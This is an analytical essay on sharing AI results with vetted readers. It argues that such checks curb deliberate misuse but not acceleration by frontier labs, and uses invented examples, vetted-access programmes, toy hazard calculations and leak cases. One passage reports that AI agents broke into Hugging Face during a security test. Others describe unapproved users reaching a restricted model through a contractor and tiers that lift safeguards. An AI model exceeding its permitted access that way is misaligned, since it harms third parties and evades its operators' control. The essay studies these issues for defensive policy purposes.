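# Why sharing AI results with vetted readers limits misuse but not acceleration

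## Two ways an AI result can do harm once others have it

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have customarily shared their papers, data, code and often their finished models freely. This spreads the benefits of research and lets scientists check and extend one another's findings, but it also gives results to people who can do harm with them. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) called this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that comes from spreading true information that can cause harm itself or enable someone to do harm.

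A shared AI result can do harm in two ways. Misuse hazard is the danger that someone who obtains a result deliberately uses it to cause harm, for instance in a cyberattack. Acceleration hazard is the danger that a result helps developers build more capable AI faster than safety work or institutions can keep up. Frontier labs are best placed to do that because they have the staff and computing power to train some of the most capable AI systems in existence. Some people think faster progress is harmless or even good. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that it could make relations between rival powers more stable. The argument here assumes that faster progress is harmful.

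A common remedy for a dangerous result is vetted access, where the owner checks the identity, credentials and purpose of people or organisations before sharing the result with them. It is one form of audience design, the choice of who sees a result, in what form and on what terms. Vetted access limits misuse fairly well but does little against acceleration, because the readers who could speed up AI most are frontier labs, which can pass these checks as lawful organisations with expert staff and a legitimate interest in the result.

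### Result A and result B

Two invented results make the difference easier to follow.

Result A is a procedure that lets an ordinary AI model, one anyone can rent or download, find exploitable flaws in software. Such a procedure would have been startling in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, its safety document for the model, reports that outside security experts found GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the program was short enough for it to read all at once, but did poorly at building working attacks on them. Models have since become far better at this.

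Thieves, extortionists and the hacking units of hostile states could use result A to do familiar kinds of harm, such as stealing data or locking a hospital out of its own records. Such harm requires bad intent. A company that runs the same procedure on its own software finds the same flaws and repairs them. A careless tester might crash a live system by accident, but that is a small part of the worry.

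Bad intent alone is not enough to cause harm, either. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, traced the path from a new capability to lasting harm, using cloned voices as their example. Attackers must know about the capability and believe it will help them. They must then be able to use it, which depends on their skills, how easily they can reproduce it and whether it fits into crimes they already commit. Finally, it must benefit them enough that they keep using it. The owner of result A might stop an attacker, or at least slow one down, at any of these steps.

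Result B is a training method that reaches the same performance with 30% less computing power. It is a capability result, meaning a finding that helps people build, train or run more capable AI systems. A training run that used to take 100 units of computing now takes 70. A lab that wants a better model can instead keep using 100 units and get the performance that would have taken about 143 units under the old method (100 divided by 0.7), provided the saving holds at the larger scale.

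A criminal gang gains next to nothing from result B, because even with a 30% discount it is far from being able to afford to train a frontier model. A frontier lab gains a great deal, and it can cause harm without intending any. Its engineers adopt the method because it is better, and the lab's next model arrives earlier or is stronger. Researchers then have less time to learn how to test and control the new systems, and governments have less time to prepare for them. This harm may have no identifiable victim, and there may be no single act that a court or a journalist could identify as its cause.

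Even the discoverer may have had no interest in speeding up AI development. Hobbhahn and Räuker's *AI acceleration from a safety perspective* loosely defines acceleration as anything that increases the pace of AI development. One of its examples, in which safety researchers accidentally find a more efficient training technique, is nearly the same as result B.

Bostrom drew a similar distinction between enemy hazard, where an adversary grows stronger by learning something, and development hazard, where progress in a field has bad consequences whoever the competitors are. He admitted that the boundary was somewhat vague. It also differs slightly from the one used here, because he counted a technology that all sorts of people could easily abuse as a development hazard, while this report counts deliberate abuse as misuse. Still, one of his military examples fits result B well. A country far ahead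 in weapons may do best to invent slowly, because its inventions leak. If it cannot stay more than about one generation ahead, inventing faster only hurries both sides towards more destructive wars.

Few real results fit one category as clearly as A and B do. A procedure that makes a model better at finding flaws in code may also make it better at programming, and a frontier lab can use that model to build its next system. Result B also carries some risk of misuse, because it makes models well behind the frontier cheaper and some of the buyers will have bad purposes. Still, the main danger of A comes from readers who want to do harm, whereas B is dangerous mainly because of what readers with ordinary purposes will do with it.

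### What developers have said about acceleration

Frontier labs themselves have counted acceleration as a risk. In the 2023 system card, OpenAI wrote that it worried about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", bad norms spreading, and advanced AI arriving sooner, all of which it called "acceleration risk". This term is broader than "acceleration hazard" because it includes the carelessness of racing labs as well as their speed.

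OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it launched GPT-4. It also asked forecasters, chosen for their track record in forecasting competitions, how changes to the launch would affect acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter launch than that of the earlier model GPT-3. OpenAI added that, in its experience, keeping quiet has limited effect when the public can easily access something new. It launched GPT-4 without the further delay.

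The passage is good evidence that a leading developer took the danger seriously enough to study it, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size. The forecasters only made predictions, and OpenAI published no figures with the summary and described the method as experimental. The exercise also concerned a product launch, which puts pressure on rivals largely by showing them what customers want. Giving a rival a training method is different, although OpenAI did list the transfer of tacit knowledge between scientists among the things that can speed up AI.

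Anthropic, another frontier lab, came closer to result B. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company classed research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities work, which it said it generally does not publish because it does not want to speed up progress. It also said that it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research. It began to release Claude once the gap with the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

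A company that keeps an efficient training method to itself is also protecting a trade secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is trying to prevent harm or protect its business. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, called this the pretext problem. She suggested that developers explain what a system does and why they are withholding parts of it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. This is easier with result A than with result B because the two differ in what there is to share.

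### What there is to share

An owner worried about either hazard has options between publishing everything and staying silent. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) divided the release of research into three choices: what to release (content), when (timing) and to whom (distribution). They also asked when each type of release is appropriate, what process should settle it, who should take part in the decision, and who should manage and pay for the arrangement. They noted that researchers already make such choices, mostly for practical or commercial reasons, and few always publish a fully runnable system.

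OpenAI used all three choices at once when it released GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. As Crootof recounts, the company first published a small version with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then one with 345 million some months later. It offered the two largest versions to a limited set of partners working on defences against malicious use. This design fits the company's main fear, which was deliberate misuse such as fake news articles and spam.

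The table lists six things that an owner of result A or result B might share. Model weights are the parameters of a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without permission. The right to query a model is weaker because the owner keeps the weights, and the user only sends requests and receives answers.

| What the owner shares | What a reader gets from result A | What a reader gets from result B |
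|---|---|---|
| A verdict ("it works") | A reason to look for such a procedure | A reason to look for such a saving |
| A measurement | How many flaws the procedure finds, and in what software | How large the saving is, and for what size of model |
| The method, in words | Enough for a skilled attacker to rebuild it | Enough for a lab's engineers to rebuild it |
| Code | A tool that an attacker with modest skills can run | The same method with less work and fewer mistakes |
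| Model weights | Little, since the model is an ordinary one | A model to run and adapt, but no direct account of how its makers trained it |
| The right to query a model | Flaws in whatever software the owner agrees to examine | Use of the model, and outputs from which to train another |

The owner can withdraw only the last of these, by closing the account, and even then the user keeps the answers already received. A user who has collected enough answers may attempt distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The reader keeps everything above the last row for good. In particular, a reader who has learned a method can reuse it on every later project. Crootof makes the general point that an owner can always release research later but can never call it back.

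The damage each form does depends on who receives it. Ovadya and Whittlestone matched research outputs to the people they would help. Finished software mostly helps attackers with little technical ability or little motivation. Detailed material such as code or training data helps those who have some ability but lack good researchers of their own. Publicity helps attackers who had not realised the technology could serve them. For result A, leaving out the code and describing the method loosely therefore shuts out a large share of potential attackers.

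Result B offers no such reassurance, because the readers who matter there are the most skilled in the field. Bostrom observed that a general idea may be "all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". Sometimes just showing that something is possible helps others, because they learn that the search will not be wasted. A frontier lab that hears "30% less computing, at full scale" learns that a saving exists and how large it is, though it must still find the method. Crootof's advice to be open about what a system can do therefore fits result B poorly, because the performance claim is itself part of what a rival wants.

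How much a demonstration alone helps a rival is uncertain. Hobbhahn and Räuker quote the research group EleutherAI as claiming that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done the moment OpenAI published the paper. EleutherAI was planning to release a similar model, so it had a motive to believe the harm was already done, and the figure looks more like emphasis than an estimate.

A lab can choose which parts of its work to publish. It could, for example, publish its safety tests in full and withhold result B. *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, an analysis of long-run strategy, describes openness about safety techniques as plausibly good for both present and future people, and predicts that the short-term effects of more openness in general would be mostly beneficial.

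Delay also helps in different ways for the two hazards. Delaying result A is useful if somebody uses the time, typically the makers of the flawed software, who can repair it before attackers learn where to look. Computer security has long relied on such delays. Delaying result B is useful even if nobody acts in the meantime, because rivals have to train without the method until they get it.

Ovadya and Whittlestone list several ways to distribute a result: public release, case-by-case requests, informal communities of trusted research groups, and a system in which people or organisations apply to be recognised as "safe" and, if they pass an audit, can see everything at a given level. They mention that the video-synthesis company Synthesia was working only with closely vetted clients. Their subject was malicious use, and in both papers they count scientific progress among the benefits of openness,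 as most scientists would. An owner who follows their list will therefore want to know whether a reader is likely to attack anyone, which is the right thing to check for result A.

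## How vetted access limits misuse

The frontier labs OpenAI and Anthropic now make this check routinely. Each runs a programme that verifies who people are and what they do before giving them AI models with fewer restrictions on security work. These models are close to result A.

### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back at least to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which asked AI researchers to consider alternatives to full openness. Researchers could share some results only with trusted organisations that met criteria such as good information security. A company could also keep an AI system on its own computers and sell access to it. It could then limit how fast customers used the system and forbid malicious uses in its terms. Today's programmes combine the two suggestions.

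OpenAI's GPT-2 partnerships were an early trial of sharing with trusted organisations. One partner studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model, and another studied whether software could detect its writing. OpenAI released the full model to everyone in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Policy researchers have since given the broader strategy a name, differential access. A developer decides who gets a powerful cyber capability, and on what terms, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. There are three approaches:

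- **Promote access.** The developer spreads a low-risk capability as widely as it can, and may subsidise defenders who adopt it.
- **Manage access.** The developer checks customers' identities and controls which functions each customer gets. This suits capabilities of medium risk.
- **Deny by default.** The developer admits only a few defenders. In the extreme case nobody but the developer and governments can use the capability.

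Who should get access depends mainly on how dangerous the capability is, but also on the defender. A developer should ask whether an organisation could keep the capability safe and how many other people depend on that organisation's security. A power company might therefore get access that a small shop would not. Denying access is also risky, because attackers may steal a similar tool or build one from a freely downloadable model, while the excluded defenders have nothing comparable.

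### The two programmes

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside a new coding model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) calls the program "an identity and trust-based framework". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that in April the company expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly checked customers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company was moving away from restricting what its models can do and towards verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities.

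On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to release generally. It named 12 organisations, including Anthropic, and extended access to over 40 more that build or maintain critical software. The 12 include a bank, several security companies and Google, which develops rival AI models. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of these, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

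On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered its less powerful models. Within six months the company had moved from a policy close to denying access by default to one of managed access.

### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how people can apply for access if the safeguards block their legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software or testing whether an attack on their own systems would succeed. Most programmers don't need to apply, because anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code or repair known flaws.

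An organisation submits one application through an administrator. It gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and describes its security work. A person applying alone shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

An ID reveals little about a person's intentions, so applicants who want to simulate attacks must provide evidence of a record in legitimate security work. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. A company that tests its own systems must confirm that someone with authority over them approves every test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can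 check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Anthropic then places the applicant in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
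| Red Team Access | Also authorised simulated attacks and building tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and damage in the physical world.

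The tiers greatly affect what a user can do. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation, and ran each one five times. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user was outside the programme. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point and the model succeeded in four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model succeeded in 34. Anthropic was testing its own safeguards, and the test did not measure how often an impostor could gain access to a tier.

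OpenAI's programme has a similar structure. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of access the company introduced in August, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work. A request may be refused because a filter around the model blocks it or because the model was trained to refuse it. Blue removes the filters, and Red provides a differently trained model. On OpenAI's collection of advanced security requests, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Customers therefore need Red access to get help with nearly all of the most dangerous work.

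The extra access often reduces a model's refusals more than it improves its abilities. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. OpenAI has since tightened access to its top tier, Red. According to its current help page, individuals cannot apply for Red, and only organisations approved for it get fewer refusals from the newest models.

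Monitoring begins after approval. Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse, and people review warnings from its automatic filters. Some customers are exempt from data retention and can still take part. OpenAI also uses automatic monitors. In April it warned that customers who wanted no data kept, or who used its models through another company's platform, might get less access because it could see less of what they were doing.

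Both companies also set rules for account security, since a thief with a vetted user's login looks just like that user. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September. Anthropic requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices for its two higher tiers. Customers may not pass their access on. A security firm with Anthropic's approval can use the model on a client's behalf, but the client receives only the finished work and never sends requests to the model.

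Finally, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants who are refused can still use the public models and may reapply after seven days.

### What has to be true for vetting to work

All this checking reduces misuse under four conditions:

1. The harm requires bad intent.
2. Most would-be attackers lack the skill to produce the capability themselves.
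3. The people admitted can use it to build defences.
4. The owner can watch what they do and withdraw their access.

Software flaws meet these conditions fairly well, though there are exceptions to each.

Intent matters because the same request can serve an attacker or a defender. In its February announcement, OpenAI gave the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. That person may want to fix the flaws or exploit them, and the request's wording doesn't show which. A filter based only on the request must either let some attackers through or turn some defenders away. Knowing who is asking lets the owner distinguish attackers from defenders more accurately. This helps much less with result B, where well-meaning people are just as likely to cause the harm.

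Even in cybersecurity, a user with good intentions can do damage. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues something its users did not want. The company had recently discovered that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Vetting customers does not prevent such incidents, so OpenAI also advises them to run security work in isolated environments and to have risky actions reviewed before they happen.

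Refusing access does little to stop an applicant who can do the same work unaided. Anthropic wrote in April that many software flaws had gone unnoticed for years because only a few experts could find and exploit them, and that AI had sharply reduced the skill required. Vetting therefore works best against criminals who have a motive but no such experts, and less well against state hacking units, which employ their own.

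Vetted access also becomes less effective over time. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, an attacker turned away by Anthropic will be able to go elsewhere sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. Vetting therefore gives defenders a head start, but how much it helps depends on how they use the time.

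### Whether defenders can use the head start

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Publication usually helps both, and the balance depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway. If attackers already have it, publishing helps defenders much more.

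In computer security, disclosing a flaw often favours defence, because the software's maker can write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing about publication to the whole world, warned that people debating the openness of AI research had borrowed this conclusion, and that it need not hold for AI. For example, nobody can send out a fix that makes people immune to convincing fake videos. Sharing only with vetted readers improves the balance by keeping many attackers out, but it cannot supply a defence where none exists.

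Result A is an easier case because it concerns software flaws, which can be repaired. Biology is harder because developing, testing and administering a vaccine takes far longer than distributing a software update, which a company can do within days. Anthropic's programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards and keeps those for biology in force at every tier.

There is good evidence that vetted defenders find flaws. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. Anthropic or its partners rated over 33,000 of these as critical or high severity. These are Anthropic's figures, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that they come from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

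There is less evidence that the partners have repaired the flaws. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian news report, cites 33 partners in the survey and just over 9,300 patches released so far, or about one patch for every 14 flaws. This ratio may understate the repairs, because one patch can fix several flaws and companies can repair their internal systems without releasing anything. Still, Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. In the meantime, each partner holds a list of unrepaired flaws that would be valuable to a thief.

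OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to identify four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that all four now have fixes. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used the models to help find six flaws in the operating system of a brand of network router. The manufacturer released fixes, and the team confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. Vetted access is supposed to help defenders find and fix flaws in this way, although this is OpenAI's account of its own customers. None of these figures, large or small, measures how many attacks the vetting prevented.

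### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Reports of unauthorized use from Glasswing's first day cast doubt on the condition that an owner can watch and withdraw access. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of people whom Anthropic had not approved had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private Discord channel that collects information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, they supported their claim of access with screenshots and a live demonstration.

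The group bypassed Anthropic's vetting. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also used information from an earlier leak elsewhere. Its members had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, and they still had access when the story appeared.

Anthropic confirmed less than this, saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside suppliers' systems. Tech Brew (2026) quotes the company as having "no evidence" that the incident affected its own systems. Anthropic did not publicly confirm the group's account of how it got in. The coverage that week did not establish how many people had used the model, what they had asked it to do or whether anyone else had found the same way in.

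If the group's account is accurate, the failure was more in security and monitoring than in the choice of applicants. Anthropic may have chosen every Glasswing member well and still have left a supplier's staff with a route to the model. The two weeks of undetected, or at least uninterrupted, use are more worrying, because an owner can withdraw access only from users it knows about. These users came to public attention because they talked to a journalist, whereas a criminal group would have kept quiet.

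The harm was apparently small, which is consistent with misuse requiring intent. The people who got access were enthusiasts who wanted to play with a new model, and they used it for that. This should not reassure Anthropic much, because it did not choose them.

The outcome would have been worse if the group had copied the model's weights. Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the computers that ran Mythos Preview, so they could still shut the group out.

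### Who counts as a defender

Vetting also raises a question of fairness. A private company decides who gets the best defensive tools, and those it leaves out face attackers who may soon have similar tools. Tech Brew contrasted the Discord group's access with an Axios report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends US civilian government networks, did not have Mythos Preview.

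OpenAI replied to this objection in its April announcement. The company said it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn’t", and would rely on "clear, objective criteria" such as identity verification and automate more of the process over time. It added that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate.

The reply is convincing for the lower tiers, where a person with a valid ID and a plausible description of their work has a fair chance, but less so for the higher ones. According to its help page, OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about that. Anthropic leaves even more to judgement. Under an earlier version of its rules, from October, it may turn down an organisation because its main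 business is not defence, because of the legal environment it works in, or because a government could force it to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible if the aim is to prevent misuse, but they also mean that an honest security team can be turned down because of the country it operates in. The US government helps review every applicant for the top tier, including foreign ones.

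An organisation's size also affects whether it can meet the requirements. A large bank already has certified testers, background checks and controlled devices, while a rural hospital may have one overworked technician. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to reduce this gap with money and wider invitations. In April, OpenAI planned to bring in hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Subsidies help defenders who can meet the requirements but cannot pay,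 though they do less for those who lack the staff to apply or to act on what the model finds.

Strict filters also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. A filter that blocks a researcher's request during an attack may delay the researcher by hours without slowing the attacker.

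Objective criteria cannot fully settle who gets access, because publishing them helps both honest applicants and attackers. If a company publishes an exact list of requirements, honest outsiders can see how to qualify and can complain if wrongly refused, but attackers can use the same list to assemble the right registration papers, certificates and references. Leaving decisions to the company's discretion makes such preparation less useful, but it gives a rejected defender little to appeal to beyond the judgement of the company that rejected them.

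## What vetting selects for, worked in numbers

Any vetting criteria a company sets will reduce harm only if the people who meet them are less dangerous than the people who don't. This is usually true for result A, the procedure for finding software flaws, but false for result B, the cheaper training method. A short calculation shows why.

Let p be the chance that a reader uses a result in the harmful way, and let u be the harm this adds if the reader does so. The hazard of an audience is the sum of p times u over all its readers:

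hazard = (p₁ × u₁) + (p₂ × u₂) + … + (pₙ × uₙ)

Because u counts only added harm, a thief who could have broken in anyway has a u near zero. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "uplift" similarly, as the harm people cause with AI beyond what they would cause without it.

Vetting changes the total only by removing readers from the sum, so it helps only if those readers have a high p times u. Turning away a suspicious-looking person who could do nothing with the result doesn't change the total.

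### The same readers for both results

The numbers for results A and B are invented and have no unit, so only their relative sizes matter. Suppose five frontier labs, 1,000 research groups and 100,000 other people would read either result if its owner published it, but only the labs and research groups would pass vetting.

| Result | Readers | Pass vetting? | Number | p | u | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
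| A | Labs and research groups | Yes | 1,005 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A | Everyone else | No | 100,000 | 0.001 | 5 | 500 |
| B | Frontier labs | Yes | 5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 |
| B | Research groups | Yes | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| B | Everyone else | No | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

If the owner publishes result A, about 100 of the 100,000 outsiders attack someone, and each adds a harm of 5. The total harm is about 500.1. If only vetted readers see it, most likely none of them attacks anyone and the total is about 0.1, so vetting removes 99.98% of the hazard.

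For result B, the hazard is 10 under open release and 9.9 under vetted release. The same checks admit the same readers and remove 1% of the hazard.

Four or five labs account for nearly all the savings from result B, so counting harmful users would be misleading. About 1,000 outsiders would use the result, slightly more than the roughly 905 vetted readers who would, but the outsiders train small models and their combined savings come to 0.1.

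This conclusion would hold even if the numbers were far off. Vetting would remove half the hazard of result B only if the outsiders were about 100 times as dangerous as assumed, for example if all of them used the method instead of one in a hundred. With result A, the vetted readers would have to be about 5,000 times as dangerous as assumed to match the outsiders, though a single bad reader could account for much of that increase.

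### What legitimacy and expertise do to p and u

Legitimacy lowers p for misuse because legitimate organisations seldom put results to harmful use. A registered security firm that broke into a hospital would risk losing its customers, and its owners would risk prison. Passing a check of registration and past work is therefore decent evidence that a firm will not attack.

With result B, the harmful use is ordinary work that nobody at the lab needs to hide from a manager or a regulator. A lab that tells the owner it wants the method to build better models is honestly describing the harmful use, so its good record does not lower p.

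In the appendices to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest how to extend their analysis of misuse to unintended harm. They replace attackers with people who are negligent or who put other goals ahead of safety, such as a student who releases a supposedly harmless computer worm that spreads much further than expected. Researchers can often prevent such harm by repairing the technology, perhaps before they publish it. The harm from Result B comes from the method working, so there is no defect to repair.

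Expertise and resources affect u. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For this reason, u for result A is 5 for an outsider and only 1 for a vetted reader. Vetted readers already have experts who can find flaws, so the procedure would add less to any attack they made.

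The zone depends on the kind of knowledge. A ready-made attack program extends it down to people with very little skill. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge, the zone extends up to the most skilled people, because almost nobody would have found it alone. Result B is close to this second kind, and only a frontier lab can use it at full scale, so a lab's u is 2,000 times a research group's.

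Skill seems to matter less for misuse than it did. In its threat report, Anthropic describes an activist hacker using stolen account keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator. Each kept up a campaign against several victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned and found that orchestration, roughly how well users direct AI through the parts of an attack, is what now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Both findings cover only people Anthropic caught, and those it missed may well be more skilled. Still, the findings strengthen the case for vetting result A, since a crowd of unskilled outsiders can do more damage than it used to. AI has not narrowed the gap between outsiders and experts in this way for result B, because a hobbyist with good advice still lacks a data centre.

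### Finding real values

Nobody has measured p and u for results like these, but researchers have worked out how to estimate parts of them. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes asking whether a system can serve a given malicious purpose, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way in practice.

How well it does so affects u, and must be measured against the tools attackers already have. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, but it did not test whether the chatbot was any better than Google. Later studies that made a comparison had less clear-cut results.

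Observed use is evidence about p. An investigator would want to know who misuses the system, for what and how often, since one person misusing it once is very different from dozens of groups doing so routinely. But attackers hide, and researchers cannot ethically give a new system to a propaganda agency to see how the agency uses it. Experts' predictions can also be wrong. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to avoid detection.

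Their framework covers only malicious use. To estimate p for result B, an owner would look at how often labs have adopted efficient methods after learning of them. The owner could measure the saving in computing power by training models with and without the method. Estimating how much harm an earlier or stronger model would cause is much harder, so u for acceleration depends more on judgement than u for most kinds of misuse does.

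### A state attacker with good credentials

Suppose one more reader passes vetting for result A and turns out to work for a state hacking programme. We can assign this reader a p of 0.5 and a u of 200, since a state has trained operators and a long list of targets. The reader adds 100 to the hazard of vetted release, about a thousand times as much as the other 1,005 vetted readers combined, bringing the total to 100.1.

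So vetting can fail against misuse for the same reason it fails against acceleration. The skills and institutional standing that get this reader through the checks also make an attack worse.

Something like this may have happened to Microsoft. Its Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives selected security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can protect their customers. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) reports that the company removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) describes a more serious case. Microsoft told members about a flaw in its SharePoint software three times between 24 June and 7 July 2025. Chinese hackers began using the flaw on 7 July, and they broke into at least half a dozen US government agencies.

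Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports only that several experts suspected a leak from MAPP, and the Chinese state hackers could have learned of the flaw in another way. FDD, a Washington research institute that wants other US companies to exclude Chinese firms from similar programmes, overstates this evidence when it says Microsoft's response appears to confirm the leak.

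The companies had good credentials. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), the researcher Mei Danowski describes two Chinese security firms, VenusTech and NSFOCUS, as among the country's oldest, with large global businesses. She thought it reasonable for Microsoft to choose them if they were not on a sanctions list. Other experts told the magazine that Chinese security companies are more willing than foreign ones to take part in offensive hacking. Chinese law also requires companies to assist state intelligence work, so even a firm with no wish to attack anyone could have a high p.

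An individual's credentials can be just as misleading. Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). He later became general manager of a US defence contractor. Over three years he stole eight components of hacking tools that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies, and he sold them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice reports that he spent the proceeds on property, watches and holidays (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). A judge sentenced him in February 2026.

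Williams would have been an excellent applicant on paper. As an employee he had far more access than most outside readers get, and one conviction is weak evidence of how often people like him misuse their access. But his case shows that p is above zero even among people governments have trusted with secrets, and that u can be very large when misuse happens.

Sometimes the state programme is itself an approved customer. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* describes the NSA apparently using Anthropic's restricted model for offence, although Anthropic was offering it to selected institutions for defence. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, citing the Financial Times, adds that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency to help it use the model. It was unclear whether anyone had used the model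 in live operations, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.

Whether this is misuse depends on whose harm the owner counts. Hacking foreign networks is part of the agency's lawful job, but the people who run those networks would call it an attack. Two owners could agree on everything the agency will do with a result and still assign very different values of p. An owner that changes its mind can at least cut off access to a model. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some of the agency's staff lost access in June to a later version.

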